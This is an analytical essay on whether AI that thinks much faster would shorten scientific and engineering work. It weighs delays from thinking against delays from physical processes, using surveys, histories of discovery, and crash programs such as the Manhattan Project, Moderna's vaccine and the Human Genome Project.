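The question ought to be easier to answer for software, which involves little hands-on work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that "doing" in software engineering is mostly "deciding," and models human effort as entirely mental. It leaves out deploying hardware, interviewing users and waiting for regulators, and notes that these would add to the human effort. They would add calendar time only to the extent that they don't overlap with the thinking.

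Without measurements, some writers guess at the share. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that AI could speed up perhaps 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics, which would limit the overall speedup to a factor of 10. For commercial aviation he suggests 30 percent, for a limit of about 1.4, because manufacturers still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. The contrast between the two fields is believable, but the numbers are illustrations. Nothing in the essay rules out a share of 50 percent in aviation, which would raise the limit to 2.

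| Field | Measure | Result | Quality as a guide to the thought-bound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory sciences | Hands-on share of research hours (新智元) | 38–41% | Estimated with a language model; omits waiting |
| Most other sciences | Same | About 4% | Same |
| One AI-assisted research project | Researcher's hours by task (*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*) | 52.5% on the software pipeline | Real but approximate; no record of waits |
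| Pure mathematics | Share that AI could speed up (Duraisamy) | 90% | Guess |
| Commercial aviation | Same | 30% | Guess |
| Product development | Active working time as a share of total time | No usable figure | Would mix thinking with handling |
| Large engineering projects | Planned schedule | No usable figure | Would show the order of tasks but not the waits inside them |

### The backlog of untested ideas

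If AI has sped up part of the thinking, the remaining delays should be easier to see. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

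A backlog grows whenever ideas arrive faster than tests finish, so the 41 percent are probably limited by some step after having the idea. Testing may still have sped up. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a year and test all ten might now have thirty and test twenty. Its backlog would grow by ten a year even though it tests twice as many ideas.

Testing a hypothesis may also be thought-bound. An economist may still need to write the code for a test, for example, and a faster mind would write it sooner. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. But only about a quarter placed their constraints in physical experiments or data collection, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026)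 interview with Codreanu. The share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. By these answers, most scientists' main constraint is something else, and part of that may be thinking.

Checking the AI's work is one such task. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Checking a mathematical proof means reading it, which is thought-bound. Checking a predicted protein function is world-bound because, as Hall points out, it requires making the protein and testing it in a living system.

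Choosing which ideas to test is also thinking, and it matters more when there are more ideas to choose from. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) counts selection among the constraints that become harder once reasoning is abundant, along with physical evidence and validation. Selection seems out of place on that list, because an AI that reasons as well as a scientist can also rank hypotheses as well, unless the ranking depends on results that nobody has yet.

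The survey has other limits. The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI. They also estimated their own savings, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, so some backlogs may have grown because AI makes mediocre ideas easier to produce.

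Even if the seven-hour figure is accurate, it measures labor saved, not calendar time. A scientist who works 52 hours a week could do the same work in 45, a gain of about 16 percent in output per hour. How much sooner a project finishes depends on whether the saved hours were on its critical path, and the scientists were not asked to time their projects. Laboratory records that dated each idea, the start of its test and its result would be much better evidence.

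### Blekhman's list of delays in biology

The geneticist Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that AI does almost nothing to shorten the main delays in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision first. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Scientists also wait for ethics and safety approvals, legal agreements between universities, sequencing machines, visas for new staff and peer review.

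Blekhman supposes that reviewing literature and generating hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project's timeline. An AI that did both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the 5 percent is hypothetical and excludes planning experiments, analyzing data and writing. If including these tasks raised the share to 20 percent, the same speedup would shorten the project by about a fifth, which is still far less than the dramatic acceleration Blekhman argues against.

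futureecon and Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, place the main bottleneck in thinking after all. They argue that progress depends most on "research taste," the ability to choose good questions, and that AI contributes least there. If they are right, speed alone may not help much, because a fast mind with ordinary taste would mostly reach ordinary questions sooner. They also cite the view of Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that taste comes largely from training data and from learning efficiently from few examples. A researcher gets much of that data by seeing how projects turn out, so acquiring taste may itself involve waiting for experiments.

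AI that could do a scientist's whole job would shorten some of the delays Blekhman describes more than others. Cells and mice would grow no faster. Training, hiring and visa delays would largely disappear, since a developer can copy a trained AI whenever a laboratory needs another researcher. Grant decisions, approvals and peer review fall in between. Peer review takes over 100 days on average, according to futureecon and Iyer, although reading a paper takes hours. AI reviewers could shorten that wait if journals accepted them, but a faster author can't. Blekhman's claim is about current AI tools, and it is much more convincing for them than for AI that could replace both the scientist and the reviewer.

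Adding up the delays would also exaggerate the time lost, because many overlap with other work. An established laboratory works on its existing grants while a funder considers the next proposal, and other scientists can read a result online before a journal accepts it. But a new laboratory that can't buy mice until its first grant arrives has to wait the full 12 to 18 months.

Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco company that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. By Blekhman's count, only one of the platform's six parts, the drug design, involves AI directly. Capable saved most of the time by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This supports Blekhman's point that better design software would not have been enough. It also shows that people can remove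 some of the delays on the list, and that they have more reason to pay to remove them once design takes hours instead of months. But not every experiment can be done in 24 hours, because, as Blekhman notes, some mouse models of disease give no meaningful result until the animals have grown old.

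## Have scientific advances waited for ideas or for tools?

Records of working time don't show why a discovery came when it did. If scientific advances have mostly depended on someone having the right idea, an AI that thinks much faster could make many discoveries from existing data, but if most needed new instruments, it would soon use up what those data can support.

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of science as led by ideas in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until results that don't fit it pile up and a new theory replaces it. Even finding a new substance can depend on theory. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774 but believed for the rest of his life that it was air without phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists of the time thought burning things gave off. Antoine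 Lavoisier concluded that oxygen was a distinct gas only in 1777. Kuhn therefore dated the discovery to between 1774 and 1777, or shortly afterwards (Schindler 2025, *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*).

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued in the essay *Of Sealing Wax and String* (1984) that new experimental techniques, often developed with no theory in mind, turned up the phenomena that theorists then explained. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions and about twenty tool-driven ones in the past 500 years. The concept-driven revolutions were quantum mechanics and those associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. In Dyson's view, new concepts explain old things in new ways, while new tools reveal new things to explain. If so, faster thinking without new data could produce only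 concept-driven revolutions.

Dyson drew on the Harvard historian Peter Galison, whose *Image and Logic* (1997) follows particle detectors from cloud chambers, which photographed single events, to electronic counters, which gathered statistics. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* describes the book as full of diagrams of instruments and circuits. Galison makes a more modest claim than Dyson, that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders each have their own traditions, and a break in one need not coincide with a break in the others. Dyson was also milder in a passage that *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces, where he called the difference between Kuhn and Galison largely one of emphasis.

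### Two discoveries that waited for tools

Dutch spectacle makers were offering telescopes for sale in 1608. Galileo built better ones, and in January 1610 he saw moons circling Jupiter. No earlier astronomer could have discovered the moons by thinking longer, because nothing in the existing records pointed to them.

Physicists had the idea of the Higgs boson decades before they had a tool that could detect it. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, and experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, detected it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider.

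Radio astronomy has many cases like Jupiter's moons. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space while looking for the source of interference on telephone links. According to *The exploration of the unknown* (Kellermann 2009), the discoveries that followed produced eight Nobel Prize winners and came from powerful new instruments, not from attempts to test a theory. A partial exception is the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe, which Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson stumbled on in 1965. The big bang theory that explains it dates from the 1940s, but few physicists had taken the theory seriously enough to look for the radiation, so better use of an old idea might have led to its discovery sooner.

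### Krauss's count of major discoveries

Alexander Krauss (2024) examined 761 major discoveries in *Redefining the scientific method*, far more cases than Dyson collected. These were all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Working mainly from the original publications, Krauss recorded whether the scientists made observations, ran an experiment, tested a hypothesis, and used a "sophisticated" method or instrument. About 94 percent of the discoveries involved observation, about 75 percent involved an experiment, and all of them involved a sophisticated method or instrument.

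The share is 100 percent mostly because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods, along with lasers and centrifuges. Statistical methods alone appear in 62 percent of the discoveries. Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes and the Nash equilibrium in game theory both count as discoveries that needed a tool, although Penrose and Nash needed little more than pencil and paper. *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* (2024), also by Krauss, likewise treats new game theory as a methodological innovation. An estimate of how much faster thinking would help should count mathematics as thought.

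The 6 percent figure for discoveries made with neither observation nor experiment is more informative, but it understates the role of ideas. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA largely by reasoning about other people's measurements, and Krauss codes their discovery as observation. The sample also leans toward experiment, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and, as Schindler notes, the physics committee was heavily biased against theoretical work until the First World War.

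More importantly, every discovery in the sample also required thinking, so a count of the tools scientists used doesn't show whether they were waiting for tools or ideas. To find the bottleneck, we need to know which came last.

*Predictable serendipity* (2026), a related study of more than 750 discoveries, does consider timing. About one in six involved a reported stroke of luck, and the study concludes that these discoveries typically came soon after a new tool made them possible. One of its examples is Wilhelm Röntgen's 1895 discovery of X-rays with an electrical discharge tube. But physicists had been using similar tubes since the 1870s, and for about twenty years nobody both noticed the rays and followed them up.

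### Swanson's unread connections

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for conclusions that followed from published findings but that nobody had drawn, because the specialists who wrote some of the findings didn't read the others. He called these conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge." *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* summarizes the method. If one set of articles connects A to B, and a separate set connects B to C, then A may affect C.

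Swanson published the first example in 1986, on Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. A few reports had found that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. According to *EpiphaNet*, Swanson then searched for articles about these blood factors that didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, and found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. He inferred that fish oil might help people with the disease. In 1988 he linked magnesium deficiency to migraine in the same way, through eleven intermediate factors.

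Doctors later tested both ideas. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own to tolerate cold for longer, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another illness. Two German trials of magnesium from 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, migraine attacks fell by about 42 percent on magnesium and 16 percent on a placebo. The other, with 69 patients, showed no benefit. Swanson's reasoning had produced two hypotheses worth testing, but these trials don't settle either of them.

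The same articles also contained many other connections. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used software to list every indirect link and ranked them by the number of intermediate factors. Fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. Later software, described in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, ranked magnesium between first and fifth, depending on the settings, using only articles from before 1988, but its developers knew which answer they wanted it to find.

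A fast mind could read all the articles behind a thousand such links in the time a person takes to read a few, and discard the implausible links. It would still need trials to find out which of the rest were true.

### How long was the discovery possible?

One way to tell the two kinds of delay apart is to compare the date of a discovery with the date when the last instrument or measurement it needed became available. If decades passed between them, scientists were probably missing an idea, but if only a year or two passed, they had probably been waiting for the tool.

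| Advance | Possible starting point | Date made | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter's moons | Telescopes go on sale, 1608 | 1610 | 2 years |
| Detection of the Higgs boson | The collider starts its main research program, 2010 | 2012 | 2 years |
| Fish oil and Raynaud's | Report that a fish-oil ingredient thins the blood, 1981 | 1986 | 5 years |
| X-ray diffraction by crystals | Discovery of X-rays, 1895 | 1912 | 17 years |
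| Theory of superconductivity | Discovery of superconductivity, 1911 | 1957 | 46 years |

The method's weakness is that judging when an advance became possible depends on hindsight. Superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some very cold metals, was discovered in 1911 and explained in 1957. The explanation needed quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the mid-1920s with the help of other experiments. An important clue came only in 1950, when experimenters using separated isotopes found that samples of a metal with heavier atoms become superconducting at a lower temperature. The wait for an idea seems to have been 46 years if counted from the discovery, but it was seven if counted from 1950.

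Spectacle makers were selling both kinds of lens needed for a simple telescope by the middle of the fifteenth century, about 150 years before the first known sale of a telescope. The delay suggests that an idea was missing, but combining two lenses may not have been enough. The historian Rolf Willach has argued that early lenses were accurate only near the center, and that the decisive step was to cover the outer part. If so, a person who held up two lenses in 1450 would have seen a blur and had little reason to continue. Someone who knew optics well might have worked out the remedy, but the optics of 1450 didn't include a theory of how telescopes form images.

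Schindler avoids some of this by measuring a narrower gap, between the first observation of something and the first correct explanation of it. The sample is 33 discoveries of new kinds of thing, or new properties of known things, that won physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024. In 19 cases, physicists observed something unexpected and then explained it, after a median delay of one year. In the other 14, they predicted something and then observed it, after a median delay of 38 years.

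The averages are less lopsided, because a few explanations took a very long time. The mean delay was 13.1 years for explanations and 26.9 years for observations. Multiplying each by the number of cases gives about 250 years of waiting for ideas and 380 years of waiting for observations. If every explanation had come instantly and the observations had taken just as long as they did, the total wait would have fallen by 40 percent, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

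This is only a rough guide to the thought-bound share. Prizes almost never go to a discovery that nobody can explain, so the sample omits puzzles that still need a new idea. It may also include too few predictions that were easy to confirm, since Schindler points out that these may be less likely to win prizes. For unexpected discoveries, time is counted only from the first observation, which leaves out the years before anybody built the instrument.

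### What a fast mind could do with existing data

On both accounts, a fast mind would have work to do without new instruments. It could look for connections like Swanson's across the whole scientific literature and try out theories for every unexplained measurement. Nobody knows how much this would yield, but much of the gain would come once, as the mind worked through the backlog. After that, it would interpret each new result almost immediately, but instruments would limit how quickly results arrived. Going by Schindler's median, unexpected observations would typically be explained about a year sooner.

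But people also have to think of the instruments. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) estimates that six of the ten methods and instruments that contributed to the most Nobel Prize discoveries cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Max von Laue's group discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912 with an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate, and the technique later provided the measurements behind the structure of DNA. Kary Mullis developed PCR, a way to copy a DNA sample millions of times, with a test tube, a few reagents and a source of heat. More than a decade before he published the method in 1985, laboratories had an enzyme that copies DNA and could make the short pieces of DNA that start the copying. These tools waited largely for ideas, so discoveries that waited for the tools were also waiting for ideas.

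Some experiments also begin with pure thought. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), the physicist Mario Krenn says he was trained to design quantum experiments by going to a blackboard and thinking very hard. He later wrote software to search for designs. Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), suggests that helping to design instruments may be AI's most important contribution to science.

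Inventing a tool on paper is rarely enough, though. Nearly all of Krauss's ten tools came out of hands-on experiment. Ernst Ruska, for example, refined one electron lens after another before he had a working electron microscope. The list also contains only successes, so it omits the money and time that other inventors spent on tools that failed. The low price of a tool's first version can also be misleading. Ernest Lawrence built a prototype particle accelerator in 1929 for about $25, or $467 in today's money, but physicists could not have used it to find the Higgs boson.

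Even a method that needs no apparatus can spread slowly. Medical researchers began running randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, in the 1940s. Krauss dates their adoption in economics to the early 2000s, although American researchers had randomly assigned families to income-support programs in 1968. Besides the idea, economists needed funding and willing participants.

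A fast mind could therefore speed up the making of some tools more than others. Biologists could have had the idea for PCR ten years earlier, and a fast mind might have needed a few days at a laboratory bench to check it. It might also have sketched a collider suitable for finding the Higgs boson soon after the particle was predicted in 1964, but engineers would still have had to develop the superconducting magnets and dig a 27-kilometer tunnel.

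## What happened in crash programs when design was quick?

A crash program is a project whose backers spend heavily to finish as soon as possible. For a few crash programs, records show when the design was ready and when the necessary materials, machines or test results arrived. We can use those dates to estimate how much sooner each project would have finished if the thinking had taken no time.

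### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.89 billion through 1945. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, $1,188 million went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and $390 million to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, received $74 million, or 4 percent of the total. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) argues from these figures that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research.

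But spending is a poor guide to how long the work took, and the dates are better evidence. The philosopher Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that spending also understates how hard the science was. Scientists cost little to hire, but no country could have found many more elite ones during the war.

The uranium bomb worked by firing one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945 and was confident enough to skip a full test, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*. The bomb needed 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Wellerstein (2025) calculates in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* that Oak Ridge had shipped 26 kilograms by early March and reached 64 only in mid-July, three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima. Even if the designers had finished the gun in 1943, they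 would still have had to wait until mid-July 1945 for enough uranium.

A different design could have shortened that wait. An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of uranium or plutonium until it sustains a rapidly growing chain reaction, and it needs less material than a gun bomb. In July 1945 the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, suggested reworking the uranium from the gun bomb into several implosion bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he didn't want a delay. If an implosion bomb needed half as much uranium, Oak Ridge had shipped enough for one by late March, 16 weeks sooner. Los Alamos didn't yet have a working implosion bomb then, so in this case faster design might have saved months.

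The laboratory had meant to use a gun for plutonium too. But in 1944, measurements of plutonium from an experimental reactor confirmed that it contained plutonium-240, a variant that would start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on July 17, and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, according to the Department of Energy.

Enough plutonium for one bomb, about 6.2 kilograms, had reached Los Alamos by May 30, 1945. From then on, thinking and experiments helped determine when the laboratory could test the bomb, which it did on July 16. Instant thinking could have brought the test forward by at most 47 days. The real saving would have been smaller, because chemists still had to turn the plutonium into metal and shape it, and the explosives needed many trial firings.

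Thinking also affected how soon the plants produced anything. In the summer of 1944 the largest plant at Oak Ridge still had no satisfactory barrier, the porous material that separates the two kinds of uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge and Hanford Come Through*. Ord notes that engineers realized only very late in the war that passing uranium through different types of plant in turn would enrich it much more efficiently.

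The wartime teams also abandoned the centrifuge. After the war, small teams got it working with fairly minor changes based on existing techniques, and it proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord blames the wartime teams for settling on a basic design too quickly. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argues that one different decision could have produced the bomb a year sooner. An AI with a hundred times as much thinking time might have reconsidered such choices, but it would still have needed to build and test the machines.

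Faster thinking could save the most time before construction starts. The United States took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and for about half of that time the government made little or no commitment. The head of its uranium committee received a British report on how to make a bomb and filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Faster thinking could not have saved all of that early period, because physicists also had to do experiments and persuade the government.

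### Lockheed's first jet fighter

In June 1943 the US Army Air Forces accepted Lockheed's proposal to build a jet fighter, the XP-80, in about 180 days. Lockheed designed and built it in 143 days, according to Waid's *History in Two*. Ortensie writes in *75th Anniversary of the P-80* that difficulties with the engine, which came from Britain, delayed its arrival until November 2.

The Air Forces accepted the XP-80 on November 16, 1943, though it couldn't yet fly. The next day its air ducts collapsed in a ground test and damaged the engine, according to History of War's *Lockheed F-80 Shooting Star*. A replacement engine arrived in late December, and the aircraft first flew on January 8, 1944, 53 days after it was accepted.

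If the flight had to wait for the replacement engine, instant design and construction would have saved only about ten days. Stronger ducts might have saved the first engine, though, and a finished airframe could then have flown in early November. That assumes the first engine was fit to fly, which is doubtful because History of War describes it as a non-flying engine.

The prototype was quick to build, but a fighter force took much longer. Lockheed had already proposed a different engine in September 1943, so the XP-80 was out of date before it flew. The next version took 132 days to build. In March 1944 the Air Forces ordered 13 more aircraft to do more of the testing at once, and Lockheed delivered the last of them in December. Two flew reconnaissance missions in Italy, but none saw combat before the war ended, more than two years after Lockheed got the contract.

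### Moderna and Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Moderna completed the first batch for human trials on February 7 and shipped it on February 24, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16, according to Gigafact, a fact-checking service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on December 18.

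Design took two of those 342 days. Making the first batch took 25, and another 38 passed before the first injection. The remaining 277 went to trials and the FDA's decision. If those 38 days had all been paperwork, and a fast AI had done both the paperwork and the design instantly, the vaccine would have arrived 40 days sooner. Some of the 277 days also went to planning and analysis, but much of that work overlapped with the trials.

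Moderna could design the vaccine in two days because researchers had done most of the thinking, and many of the experiments, years earlier. The vaccine uses messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein, so adapting it to a new virus mainly means choosing a new sequence. Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline* lists 2019 results from human trials of similar vaccines against influenza and cytomegalovirus. Scientists studying related coronaviruses had also worked out how to hold the protein in the right shape.

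Companies usually wait to mass-produce a vaccine until trials show that it works, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, paid manufacturers to produce doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose that money.

Overlapping the trials with production saves the length of whichever is shorter. Suppose early production costs *C*, the vaccine has a probability *P* of succeeding, and having the doses sooner is worth *V*. If a failed vaccine's doses are worthless, the gamble pays when

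*P* × *V* > (1 − *P*) × *C*

With a one-in-five chance of success, the time saved has to be worth more than four times the cost of the doses. In a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, the time saved could easily be worth that much.

Moderna's deliveries give a rough idea of the saving. When the FDA authorized its vaccine, Moderna (2020) expected to deliver about 20 million doses by the end of the month. It later told the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021) that it had delivered 17.8 million by then. Its testimony implies a delivery rate of only about 10 million doses a month in late 2020. If Moderna had waited for authorization to start production, it would first have had to set up the production lines, and delivering 17.8 million doses at that rate would then have taken more than seven weeks.

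The Manhattan Project took a similar risk by building the reactors at Hanford before Los Alamos had a working plutonium bomb. For a time in 1944, it seemed that the plutonium might be useless for the war. But if the government had waited for a proven design before building the reactors, the bomb would have come much later.

Operation Warp Speed couldn't overlap every step. Volunteers in Moderna's main trial received two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after the second. Those two waits add up to about three months for a typical volunteer. The trial also had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the virus to show whether the vaccine protected people. Enrolling more people makes infections accumulate sooner but doesn't shorten the two months of follow-up.

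### The Human Genome Project

Reading the human genome was also slow physical work, but it became much faster during the project. The genome has about three billion letters, and laboratories can read different pieces at the same time. Early machines separated DNA fragments on slabs of gel that technicians prepared and loaded by hand. By the late 1990s, newer machines separated them in thin tubes that the machines refilled automatically, and large sequencing centers ran many of these machines around the clock.

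In roughly fifteen months up to June 2000, the share of the genome in the public draft rose from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) credits the early finish partly to a deliberate focus on developing technology. Competition from Celera, a private company, also helped. Celera announced in May 1998 that it would sequence the genome within three years, and that September the public project moved its deadline forward to the end of 2003, as Relias Media's *Feds finish human genetics map early* reported.

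Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people finding and removing bottlenecks. They write that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that most of the genome was mapped in the final two years (*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

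Congress had expected the Human Genome Project to run until the end of 2005, but the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) declared it complete in April 2003. In the same announcement, NHGRI put the cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a projection of $3 billion. The saving is less certain, because NHGRI also acknowledges that precise accounting was difficult and that about $3 billion is close to the true figure.

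The claim about the final two years is misleading, because laboratories had already read most of the genome before then. The project published its draft in 2001, and NHGRI's *2003* describes the later work as turning that draft into finished sequence, with few gaps and no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Most of the genome reached that standard in the last two years. The finished version left out some regions that the technology of the time couldn't handle, and other scientists didn't complete those until 2022.

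Even so, the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's broader point that people can speed up a slow physical step. The improvement was greater than finishing in 12.5 years instead of 15 suggests, because the original plan already allowed for better methods. The main sequencing effort began in March 1999, about four years before the project ended. If the machines and methods of 1999 had existed in 1990, the project might have taken about four years. But faster thinking alone wouldn't have produced them, because engineers also had to build and test prototypes, and laboratories had to map the genome before they could put the pieces in order.

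### Comparing the projects

These estimates use the same calculation for each project, which keeps the dates of the physical steps fixed except where the last column counts work on those steps as thinking.

| Project | Actual time | Time if thinking were instant | Speed-up | What counts as thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, from September 1942 until the uranium was ready | 34 months | 34 months | 1.0 | Designing the gun |
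| US bomb program, from the discovery of fission | 6.5 years | 3 years | 2.2 | Everything before the major government commitment |
| Plutonium bomb, from the switch to implosion until the test | 364 days | 317 days | 1.15 | Everything after enough plutonium had arrived |
| XP-80, from the start of work until the first flight | 196 days | 129–186 days | 1.05–1.5 | Designing and building the airframe |
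| Moderna's vaccine, from sequence to authorization | 342 days | 302–340 days | 1.01–1.13 | Design, with or without the delay before the first dose |
| Human Genome Project | 12.5 years | 4 years | 3 | Developing the methods in use by 1999 |

The two largest figures depend on the most generous assumptions, which treat years of political delay or engineering as pure thought. But they also show that a fast mind could help most by deciding to start sooner and by finding a faster physical method. Speeding up the design of the final product made much less difference.

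This section covers only projects where design was quick, which makes design look less important than it usually is. Designing an HIV vaccine has been much slower. Scientists identified the virus in the early 1980s, but there is still no licensed vaccine because nobody has found a design that works, although the search has also required long trials.

Successful projects also don't show how much delay a missing idea can cause. Ord compares the American bomb program with those of the other major powers and finds several delays caused by mistakes in thinking. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out within days that a reactor should have lumps of uranium spaced through the material that slows the neutrons. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures of the two, which wouldn't work with natural uranium, until spies brought news of the Western reactors in 1943. They then found Szilard's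 arrangement almost at once. German physicists didn't try it until February 1945.

Wellerstein thinks Germany's scientific mistakes mattered much less than its failure to start an industrial program. The two are hard to separate, because a government is unlikely to pay for huge plants before its scientists can show that a bomb is feasible. Ord suggests that Germany's inefficient reactor designs may have contributed to its decision to lower the work's priority.

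These projects also had unusual funding and priority. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people and had high priority for scarce materials. Operation Warp Speed could back several vaccines at once, and only two had US authorization by the end of 2020. An ordinary laboratory often waits for funding or for its turn on a machine, so faster thinking might shorten its projects even less, unless the main delay is work waiting for its researchers' attention.

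The goals were also unusually clear. It is easy to tell when a bomb, a flying prototype, an effective vaccine or a genome sequence is finished. Researchers with a vaguer goal, such as understanding how memory works, spend more time deciding what to look for, and they could do at least some of that sooner if they thought faster.

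## Which physical and clinical waits cannot be cut?

Whether anyone can shorten a wait depends on its cause. The bomb program waited for uranium, which more enrichment plants would have produced sooner. The vaccine program waited for two months of follow-up on its volunteers, and enrolling more of them wouldn't have shortened that period.

| Cause of the wait | Examples | Does money help? | Does redesign help? | Does parallel work help? |
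|---|---|---|---|---|
| A natural process with its own rate | Cell growth, aging, seasons, corrosion | Rarely | Sometimes, by changing the conditions | It gives more results, but no sooner |
| A production process with many ordered steps | Making a computer chip | A little, by buying priority or spare machines | Yes, if it removes steps | It gives more chips, but the first comes no sooner |
| A queue for scarce equipment | Power transformers, telescope time | Yes, once someone has built more equipment | Yes, if other equipment will do | Yes, a second machine shortens the queue |
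| A chosen safety margin | Follow-up in a drug trial | Not directly | Yes, if better evidence justifies a smaller margin | Yes, if other work can go on meanwhile |

Engineers can shorten some natural processes with heat. To find out how long an electronic part will last, they run it in an oven, where many kinds of wear go faster by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and oven temperatures in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy needed to set off the wear. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 55°C wears out 78 times as fast at 125°C, so six weeks in the oven cause as much wear as almost nine years of normal use. If *E* is actually 0.5 electronvolts, six weeks match only 2.6 years. The method also fails if the heat causes a different kind of damage from normal use.

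Human cells die a few degrees above body temperature, so heat can't be used to shorten the wait for a cell culture. Plant breeders, however, can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under lamps that stay on for 22 hours a day.

Queues are much easier to shorten. In the simplest model, jobs arrive at random at one machine. If the machine is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average job waits *u*/(1 − *u*) job-lengths before it starts. At 95 percent busy, that is 19 job-lengths. A second machine serving the same queue would cut the wait to about 0.3 job-lengths. But faster thinking can make a queue longer. If faster designers send the single machine 4 percent more work, it will be busy 98.8 percent of the time and the average wait will rise to 82 job-lengths.

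### Chips and the factories that make them

An advanced chip typically spends about three months in the factory. Machines build it on a silicon wafer in dozens of patterned layers, and each layer takes a cycle of coating, exposing to light, etching, cleaning and measuring. The process has more than a thousand steps, which have to happen in order because each layer lies on top of the last. Packaging and testing then add several weeks.

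Wafers spend much of the three months waiting for machines. They are commonly in the factory for two to three times as long as the processing takes, because owners keep the machines busy to recover what they cost. If no wafer ever waited, the 13 weeks might fall to four to seven. Factories already sell some of this saving by moving urgent batches to the front of the queue, which delays the other batches.

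Designers learn whether a chip works only when it comes back from fabrication. At 13 weeks a round, they get at most four rounds a year. Simulation catches many errors beforehand, so they need fewer rounds.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that chip factories begun between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States and 584 in Japan. Builders have to lay foundations that damp vibration, finish the clean rooms, install hundreds of machines and then adjust the process until enough of the chips work.

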